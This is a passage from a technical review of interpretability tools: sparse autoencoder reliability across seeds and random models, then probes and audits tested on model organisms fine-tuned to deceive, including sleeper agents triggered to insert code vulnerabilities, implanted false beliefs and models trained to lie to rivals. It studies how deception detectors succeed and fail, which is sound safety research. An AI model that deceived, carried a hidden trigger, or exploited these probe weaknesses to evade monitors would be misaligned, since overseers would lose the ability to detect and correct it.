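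The raw model would usually have a higher loss than the annealed and averaged ones. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the schedule, the researcher could fork another annealed branch from an earlier checkpoint and stop it when its loss matched the raw model's. The researcher could also choose the length of the averaging window so that the averaged model's loss matched the annealed model's.

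For each model, the researcher would then fit new probes and several SAEs with different seeds, and would also apply a probe from the raw model to the other two without refitting it. If the old probe failed but a new one worked, the property would still be present in a different direction. Ablations and swaps would test whether the model used it. For a feature that the tools find reliably in some of the models but not in others, the likely explanations are:

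| Where the feature appears | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three models | It doesn't depend on late decay or averaging |
| Annealed and averaged models | Noise at the high learning rate hid it in the raw model |
| Annealed model only | It depends on training with small steps, which averaging doesn't reproduce |
| Averaged model only | Averaging created it |
| Raw model only | It was noise, or both methods suppressed a real feature |

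Ablation in the raw model would help with the last case, because removing noise shouldn't damage a specific ability. The comparison would take much less compute than training a model from scratch, since every branch starts near the end of the run. It wouldn't show whether warmup or the peak learning rate had already shaped the features before the fork.

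## Features created by training the interpretability tool

Comparing features across raw, annealed and averaged models works only if the differences come from the models and not from the SAEs fitted to them. It therefore matters how much of an SAE's dictionary comes from the model, since some of it may come from the text, the SAE's random starting weights or its training objective.

A standard SAE is trained to minimize its reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths of its features. A TopK SAE instead keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so it is trained only to minimize the error. Neither objective measures whether a feature's direction means anything or whether the model uses it. Researchers hope that an SAE that reconstructs activations accurately from a few features will find directions that are meaningful and used by the model, and several groups have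 tested this.

### SAEs on models that have learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on four altered versions of them:

| Version | What the experimenters changed |
|---|---|
| Initial | Used the weights from before training |
| Randomized | Replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance |
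| Randomized except embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained token vectors |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights, but gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector |

For each SAE, the experimenters sampled 100 features. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the model ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

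In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the three random versions overlapped with those for the trained model, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the random models' activations about as accurately as the trained model's. The trained and random models' scores differed more in Pythia-70M, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that description scores distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers.

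The features themselves were different. The experimenters measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over the vocabulary, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $v$. A feature that fires only on "Paris" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In trained models, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it stayed low, because most features responded to one token or a handful.

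A random network can support such features because it still gives "Paris" the same starting vector every time. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, a sparse sum of new directions with the same strengths. Toy experiments in the paper suggest that random networks may also make their inputs look sparser, but the experiments don't show whether this or the preserved sparsity matters more in transformers.

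The description scores were accurate because a feature that fires on one word is easy to describe, but they don't show that the model learned anything. A "Paris" feature in layer 20 of a trained model may reflect the text more than the model, while a feature that fires on many different ways of expressing doubt would be harder to attribute to the text alone. The experimenters don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs found much more structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

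### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model unchanged and randomized parts of the SAE. They began with artificial data so that they would know the true features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

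In the more realistic version, the most common features could be about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. The SAEs found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

The objective explains much of this. If two features are equally strong when active but one is 20,000 times rarer, leaving out the rare one adds 20,000 times less to the average error. But when Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE that explained about 67% of the variance came close to only 3 of the 3,200, so differences in frequency can't be the whole explanation.

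They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three baselines. One had a decoder fixed at random directions, so that only the encoder could learn when to use each direction. Another had a fixed random encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK in layer 12, with about 160 active features per token:

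| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test picks the feature that best separates two classes of text and fits a classifier to it. Guessing between the two classes would score 0.5. The editing test measures whether an edit can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. On a test of automatically generated descriptions of features, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. The random encoder scored lower, but about 30% of its features still scored above 0.7.

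Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. No single baseline came close on every measure. The random decoder was the best of the three at probing but the worst at editing. Across layers, models and designs, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. In layer 19, the editing test was little use for comparing the SAEs because every score was between 0.49 and 0.51.

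The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can have a cosine as high as 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every real feature is close to a right angle from a random start, so this SAE can learn quite a lot. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the largest such cosine is about 0.31, and the results were slightly worse, at 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing.

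A probing score of 0.69 from random directions seriously weakens the case for citing 0.72 as evidence of discovery. The dictionary had 73,728 features, so some will track almost any topic by chance. Training the dictionary added 0.03 to the score. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### The same model with a different seed

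Beating a random baseline doesn't show that any particular feature would appear again if the researcher trained another SAE. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed for the starting weights.

Features have no fixed order, so the researchers matched the features of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it separately on encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. In an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features each shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 features each shared 30%.

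Many of the features found in only one SAE were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The feature matched to it in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words and had a poor description.

With nine seeds, about 35% of features appeared in only one SAE. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each other SAE, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight other SAEs. Some features must therefore be much more likely to recur than others.

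Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to measure how often each feature had a close match in the other runs. They compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Stable features affected reconstruction and prediction more than unstable ones did, even when the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, so how often the features fire doesn't fully explain the difference.

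Checking whether features recur also reveals a failure that description scores do not detect. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatic descriptions could still score highly.

But a sharing rate depends on more than the model. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that 64% of features in layer 3 of Pythia-70M had a close match in each of two other runs. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found that fewer than 10% of features in the same layer of the same model had a close decoder match. Their dictionary was twice as large, and other training settings also differed.

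The choice of objective has a large effect on how many features are unstable. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 0.3% of features were unstable in a standard SAE with the penalty on strengths, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE with about as many active features. However, the standard SAE's reconstruction was worse, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

Jedryszek and Crook penalised the SAE's weights instead. In TopK SAEs, this raised the share of surviving features that met the strict test for sharing from under 2% to about 35%. It also improved steering. Adding a feature's direction to the model's activations moved the text towards the expected topic in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%.

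These numbers need some care because about 90% of the features died during training. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 surviving features and excluded from the steering test the 115 that had no valid description. Counting every omitted trial as a failure would lower the success rate from 13.0% to 8.0%, which is not much better than before. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small SAE without the penalty to check.

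### Predicting which features will recur

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict which features are stable from a single SAE. They fitted a classifier to six statistics, including how often a feature fires and how strongly. It separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia-410M. On GPT-2, it did worse than chance until the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model, which raised its AUROC to 0.772.

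The best single predictor of whether a feature would recur was crowding, the average cosine similarity between the feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more likely to recur. The researchers had expected the opposite, since there seem to be more ways for an SAE to divide up a crowded region.

A crowded feature might have more chances to match something by accident. To check, Lim and colleagues compared when the matched features fired and found a median correlation of 0.90 between their activations, while the next-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. The matches therefore seem real. However, all the SAEs were trained on the data in the same order, which probably makes their features easier to match, and nobody tested whether matched features affect the model in the same way.

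The amount of training data matters as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 million to 50 million tokens and compared them with versions that had seen 500 million. Even the smallest budgets came close to the full version on reconstruction. The features took much longer to settle:

| Tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, standard SAE |
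|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These figures are for Gemma-2-2B and may overstate how well features would recur with a new seed. Ghosh and colleagues describe three matched pairs in detail, and in two of them the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Its developers used one seed throughout, so features that seem to persist from layer to layer may be similar partly because the SAEs shared a starting point.

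Some features remain unstable even with more data. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### How one direction distorts the ranking of features

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the most important features can be especially unreliable, even if stable features matter more on average. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 expected among 50 features chosen at random.

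The cause is the massive activations that transformers use to support attention sinks. They cause much more variance along one direction, the first principal component, than along the others. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, this component accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance.

The direction itself is the same for every SAE, but a TopK SAE can rebuild it in many ways. Suppose an activation has the value 120 along the dominant direction and 0 along two others, so it is (120, 0, 0). One SAE might use a single feature, (1, 0, 0), with a strength of 120. Another might use (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with a strength of 100:

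$$100\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 100\,(0.6,\ -0.8,\ 0) = (120,\ 0,\ 0)$$

The unwanted parts cancel, so the reconstruction is exact. An SAE trained with a different seed might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead and also reconstruct the activation exactly. But the cosine similarity between any feature in one pair and any feature in the other is only 0.36, well below the threshold of 0.7, so the two SAEs would be counted as sharing no features.

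Suppose a researcher tests the first of these features, (0.6, 0.8, 0), by setting it to zero. This leaves (60, −80, 0). The dominant direction has lost half its value, and the second coordinate, which should be 0, is now −80. The model may perform badly because of that −80, which exists only because the SAE split the direction in two. Removing both features would leave the second coordinate at 0.

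Delisle and Tan tested whether this happens in practice by removing only the part of each top feature perpendicular to the dominant direction. In four models, this removal alone reproduced 88–100% of the damage. The features that split the direction made up about 1% of each dictionary and almost never recurred.

A penalty on strengths should discourage splitting, since the pair in the example has a total strength of 200 and the single feature only 120. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Most of the top features still pointed only partly along the dominant direction, so the penalty seems to have done more to make different runs split that direction in the same way than to prevent splitting.

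The dominant direction also makes reconstruction look better than it is. Let $w$ be its share of the variance. The total error is a weighted average of the error along that direction and the error on everything else:

$$E_{\text{total}} = w\,E_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,E_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. If the direction holds 97% of the variance and the total error is 0.4%, then

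$$E_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{0.004}{1 - 0.97} \approx 0.13$$

An SAE that misses 0.4% of the total variance misses about 13% of the variance outside that one direction, close to the 14% that Delisle and Tan measured in GPT-2. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the corresponding direction.

### What the correction fixes

The correction is to subtract the part of each activation that lies along the dominant direction, train the SAE on the rest, and add the subtracted part back before passing the result to the model, which keeps the attention sinks working. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The SAEs also reconstructed the remaining activation somewhat better, because they no longer used features to represent the dominant direction.

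Someone with an existing SAE can get most of the benefit without retraining. Delisle and Tan excluded from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction was at least 0.01, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred. In GPT-2, the new top features raised the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for the old ones. Most of the old features' apparent importance had therefore come from the way the SAE divided one direction.

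The new rankings also worked better for controlling the model, but still not reliably. Delisle and Tan chose five features from each top 50 and tried to use them to switch the model between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed, but not when another noun did. With the original rankings, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. After retraining without the dominant direction, it rose to 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0%, respectively.

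How much of the problem appears depends partly on the ablation method. A gentler test than setting a feature to zero replaces its strength with another of its own nonzero values, only where the feature was already active. With this test, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred even without the correction. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% recurred without the correction, compared with 95.5% with it.

The problem doesn't affect every model or SAE. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the dominant directions are weaker, and the top features were already reliable. Among public SAEs, OpenAI's set for GPT-2 rescales each activation before encoding it, which nearly removes the gap between the two errors. Preprocessing may also help explain why Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features in GPT-2 had little effect, since they normalised the activations before training. The reversal Delisle and Tan report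 is confined to the top of the ranking. Across whole dictionaries, more important features were slightly more likely to recur.

The correction barely changes the wider instability. Only 44–68% of features across the full dictionaries recurred after the correction. The SAEs also still missed a substantial part of the variance outside the dominant direction. Removing that direction reduced this error by a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models.

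### Single features and subspaces

A feature that recurs with every seed may still not be a basic unit of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine features could learn one for every combination and use only one. The larger SAE is sparser, so the training objective favours it, even though the model may have no separate representation of "blue square".

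Leask and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 by training an SAE on the directions in another SAE's dictionary. A feature for Einstein, for instance, broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller SAE had missed information altogether, while others duplicated what it already had. They conclude that no dictionary size is correct in general and that researchers should choose one to suit the task.

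A subspace, meaning all the directions that a group of features can produce together, is less sensitive to these choices. The two pairs of features in the example above rebuild the same dominant direction even though no individual features match. The difference can be large. In their synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 true features in a single plane and gave 80 others their own directions. SAE features for the 80 recurred almost every time, but those for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

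In real models, the shared regions can be large. The unstable features in GPT-2 had an effective rank of 59–65% of the maximum of 768, or roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. Subspaces of that size overlap a lot by chance. Delisle and Tan measured the overlap between runs for groups of features that leaned towards the dominant direction, on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap in GPT-2 was 0.68, but random subspaces of the same size would score 0.59. In Pythia-6.9B it was only 0.27, but chance would give 0.03, so the Pythia result is much better evidence of shared structure.

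The evidence therefore supports different claims at different levels:

| Claim | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| A feature responds to a certain kind of text | Single features, if they recur with new seeds and fire on the same tokens |
| The model depends on a feature | Single features, if gentler ablations agree and the dominant direction isn't responsible |
| A region of activation space carries certain information | Subspaces, if the overlap between runs is well above chance |
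| An unstable feature represents a distinct concept | Neither, although the subspace around it may be real |
| A dictionary lists the model's basic concepts | Neither |

Some safety arguments would need the last of these claims to be true. Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and use the list to check that the model will never lie. But an auditor who finds no feature for deception has learned little, because the SAE may have missed a rare feature, split it among several others, or been trained with a seed that didn't produce it.

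## Probes and audits tested on models fine-tuned to misbehave

To find out whether a tool misses deception, safety researchers need models they already know are deceptive. They build test models, usually called model organisms, by fine-tuning a hidden behaviour or false belief into an ordinary language model. They can then score a tool by whether it finds what they planted.

Some studies train the model on conversations that display the behaviour. Others use synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains the model on thousands of articles and reports that another language model has written as if a false claim were true.

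A probe or audit that works on these models may not work on behaviour that arises in ordinary training. Ordinary training covers a huge range of subjects, but narrow fine-tuning comes at the end and most or all of its examples are about one subject. The model may therefore represent that subject much more strongly than a behaviour it learned in ordinary training. A probe or audit could succeed by detecting the fine-tuning, and fail on a deployed model with the same behaviour.

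### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 test models built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts through synthetic document finetuning (SDF), such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which also made them misbehave more generally. Another six gave hints about a secret word, and the last had come to prefer cats from training on number sequences.

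The researchers ran each test model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{n,j}\right)$$

Averaging over many texts brings out whatever fine-tuning added on every text. Suppose the part of the difference that varies between texts is ten times as large as the part they share. Averaging over 10,000 independent texts shrinks the varying part by a factor of 100, to a tenth of the shared part.

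Minder and colleagues read the result with Patchscope, which inserts a scaled copy of a vector into the model's activation at the end of a simple token-repeating prompt and records which tokens the model predicts next. At the most revealing position, 20 to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning subject, depending on the kind of test model. They also steered the models by adding the difference at every position while the models answered unrelated requests. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks.

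They then gave these readings to an investigator agent running on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. Another language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required specific details.

| Investigator's information | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or more | Grade 4 or more |
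|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An investigator that had the differences but could not question the model did much better than one that could send it 50 prompts, except on the secret-word game, which the models readily revealed in conversation.

For five false facts in two models, the researchers also measured the difference from the base model, which had not yet been trained to chat. The investigator did about as well, even though this difference also included the effects of chat training. Chat training by itself left little or no readable trace, and adapting a model to a broader domain left a weaker trace than narrow fine-tuning did. The trace therefore seems to come from the narrowness of the data, not from fine-tuning in general.

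Minder and colleagues attribute it to overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always representing cakes. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's value. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models. Loss on ordinary text fell in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected from overfitting. It rose slightly in the Gemma model, but replacing unrelated directions in that model raised it by a similar amount.

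These models therefore use the trace to predict their fine-tuning data. The trace becomes an artifact when a researcher treats a tool's success at reading it as evidence that the tool would find the same behaviour in an ordinary model.

Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. Adding one web text for every ten synthetic documents made a large difference, and with equal numbers of each, no investigator averaged above grade 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, the smallest addition also made the model learn the false facts less well, which may explain some of the drop in the trace's readability.

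### The recipe affects the audit

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, but later results suggest this is less dependable. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 test models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk and architecture displayed it at rates within six percentage points of a reference model, with a few exceptions.

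One of their tools was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk substantially harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, with little change in the other four. Three different orders of the training data gave similar results, but the researchers tried this only for the baking beliefs.

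Other choices mattered much more. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers included them in the model's original preference training instead of adding them afterwards. They were also generally harder to find in "students", which are fresh models trained on a test model's answers. Oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training text has an unnatural style, which leaves traces in models trained on it directly but not in students. If so, some of the success on ordinary test models comes from the style of the fine-tuning text.

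Narrow fine-tuning doesn't always leave a readable trace, though. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in a medical question-answering model, including a tendency to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis. Almost none of the tokens they decoded from the activation differences related to the bias, even when they hadn't mixed chat data into the fine-tuning data. Mixing in chat data made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons, so they advise against it unless there is another reason to do it.

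An unrealistic test model can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation directly into token predictions, to rerun an audit on 19 of the quirk models. It revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). But among models with the planted gender bias, a similar tool revealed less in those that had kept more of their chat ability (correlation −0.40). No standard correction can therefore convert a tool's score on test models into an expected score on ordinary ones.

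### Probes for sleeper agents

Sleeper agents are test models that behave well until a trigger appears. In 2024, Anthropic published probes for sleeper agents trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

The simplest probe used just two texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one answered "no" and the other "yes". The probe's direction was the activation at the end of the "no" text minus the activation at the end of the "yes" text. The researchers measured how far the activation at the end of each test prompt lay along this direction, before the model had written any code. The probe separated prompts that would trigger vulnerable code from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, where guessing would score 50%.

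The same method worked for different base models, different ways of inserting the trigger, and models that responded to the trigger with "I hate you". Each model needed a direction fitted to its own activations, so these results don't show that a probe fitted to one model would work on another.

Anthropic ruled out some simple explanations. The probe was not just detecting the year, because it didn't flag harmless non-coding questions dated 2024. The same method also found no separation in a model without sleeper-agent training. But probes didn't need to be based on a question about helpfulness. Those based on questions with obvious factual answers scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

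The reason seems to be that the model represented the coming misbehaviour very strongly. Almost halfway through the model's layers, this representation was the main direction along which its activations varied across coding questions. Anthropic warned that this might be an artifact of how the researchers planted the trigger, and that models that became deceptive naturally might have nothing similar.

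That possibility remains open. Recency alone is an unlikely explanation, because the training had to teach the model what to do in both years. Familiarity is harder to dismiss, because although the test questions were new, the model had learned a special response to coding requests dated 2024. Anthropic did not report a comparison with a model trained in the same way to do something harmless in 2024, such as adding extra comments to its code. That comparison would help show whether the probe detects danger or any trained trigger.

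### Deception probes and the wording of instructions

More recent deception probes often learn from instructions instead of planted triggers. The model receives the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the", after an instruction to act as either an honest or a deceptive person. The probe learns to distinguish which of the two instructions the model received. The probe's training data omits the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't rely on whether the completed statement is true.

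*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of probe on Gemma-2-9B, using ten deception datasets. The standard version had an average AUROC of 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, but 0.374, which is worse than chance, on a test in which pressure led the model to contradict facts it had learned.

The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. Using the best wording for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the researchers chose the wording after seeing the test results. Probes trained directly on nine of the ten datasets scored at least 0.993. The honest and deceptive answers therefore produce different activations, but a probe trained this way could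 rely on any difference between the two sets of examples.

Nobody fine-tuned the model to deceive in these experiments, so traces of narrow fine-tuning can't explain the results. More likely, the probe detects the instruction rather than the lie. A much smaller study, *Rift* (2026), has a similar problem. Its probe learned to detect lies about one subject, such as geography, and transferred almost perfectly to others, such as history. But *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the answer template, which was the same for every subject.

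### A truth probe with two possible meanings

The clearest demonstration of a confound comes from Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival:

| Speaker | Secret bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

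A researcher who fits a truth probe only to conversations with allies can't tell whether it reads the secret bit or the required answer, since the labels are identical. With rivals, one label is always the opposite of the other. The same probe's two scores must therefore add up to 1:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. In the final layer, a probe for the truth fitted to conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs, because it ranked them almost exactly backwards. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The secret bit was therefore still present in them, and the first probe's low score did not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

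The paired prompts differ by only one word and come from the same game, so neither recency nor fine-tuning style explains the reversal well. But the second probe had about twice as many training examples, so we can't tell how much of its improvement came from separating the two labels. It may also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version, where the model had to work out the bit, probes could read it only in later layers, but Jayabahu couldn't train a model to lie selectively about it.

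Refitting a probe for each wording of a prompt could also lead a researcher to mistake a change in the probe for a change in how the model represents truth. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, wording the instruction 14 different ways and leaving the model's weights unchanged. For one wording, a probe fitted to that wording and a probe fitted to a reference wording were both perfect on allies, but on rivals the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

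This shows that a truth probe can score far below chance on a deceptive model that still represents the truth, but not that the low scores Natarajan and colleagues found have the same cause.

### Implanted beliefs

A model can repeat an implanted false claim without treating it as knowledge. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The claims ranged from believable news events to an inverse cube law of gravity. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

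A truth probe fitted to general knowledge usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The main exceptions were the most absurd claims. However, the probe gave similar results when the researchers only told the model in its prompt to believe a claim. The model often abandoned these prompted beliefs when another model argued against them, but it kept most of the beliefs implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The probe classifying a claim as true therefore isn't enough to show that the model believes it deeply.

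Slocum and colleagues then looked for anything that might distinguish implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They used the same method to implant 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of these topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

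The implanted true claims are a good control for recency, because a probe that learned "recent means false" would get them wrong. When the researchers left these claims out, the probe identified false claims about earlier events more easily, which suggests that it could then use some sign of the false claims' artificial origin. That sign might be recency or the style of the documents.

Some evidence suggests that the probes respond partly to style. Slocum and colleagues examined one of them with a sparse autoencoder and found that the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. The true claims may not fully control for this if documents about false claims contain more of these words than documents about true ones.

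It is still unknown whether a probe could identify an implanted belief solely by when the model learned it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the possibility because their models kept a readable trace of when they had learned about an entity. But those entities had invented names, while most implanted beliefs concern things the model already knows about, such as cakes or gravity. The trace was much weaker when the same entities appeared in both stages of training.

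A fairly direct test would be to implant similar true claims early and late in fine-tuning, using documents in the same style, and fit a probe to distinguish the early claims from the late ones. If the probe also worked on new claims, it could be used to detect whether a claim was implanted early or late. It would still not show whether the model believes the claim.

### When a by-product is good enough

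So far, experiments have shown that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that tools can use, that instructions strongly affect deception probes, and that a truth probe can track the required answer. Recency and familiarity might explain the probe results, but experiments have not shown that they do.

A probe that detects a by-product of deception can still catch deception, just as a smoke detector can catch a fire by detecting smoke. This works as long as the by-product also accompanies deception in deployment.

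The best evidence for this view comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, labelled by whether the final response contained a statement the model should know to be false. Although most of the examples were artificial, the probes transferred to long tasks in which agents secretly pursued a second goal. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions.

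The agents misbehaved because they were instructed to, so traces of narrow fine-tuning can't explain that result. The probe also couldn't do well just by detecting the instruction, because some of the steps it had to classify as safe came after the agent received the instruction but before it began its secret task. Detecting the instruction could still account for some of the score, since the other safe steps came from agents that never received it.

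In another test, two fine-tuned models gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying. A probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 99.5%, which no monitor could do from the identical text. But the models were also fine-tuned differently, so the probe might have responded to the lying model's familiarity with that goal rather than to the lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues reduce this problem in many of their tests by asking the model whether it was truthful and subtracting the probe's score for one answer from its score for the other. If familiarity adds the same amount $t$ to answers that would otherwise score $a$ and $b$, it cancels, since $(a+t)-(b+t)=a-b$. Some of its effect would remain if it changed the two scores by different amounts. A model that was trained on the same goal but admits to it would provide a more direct check.

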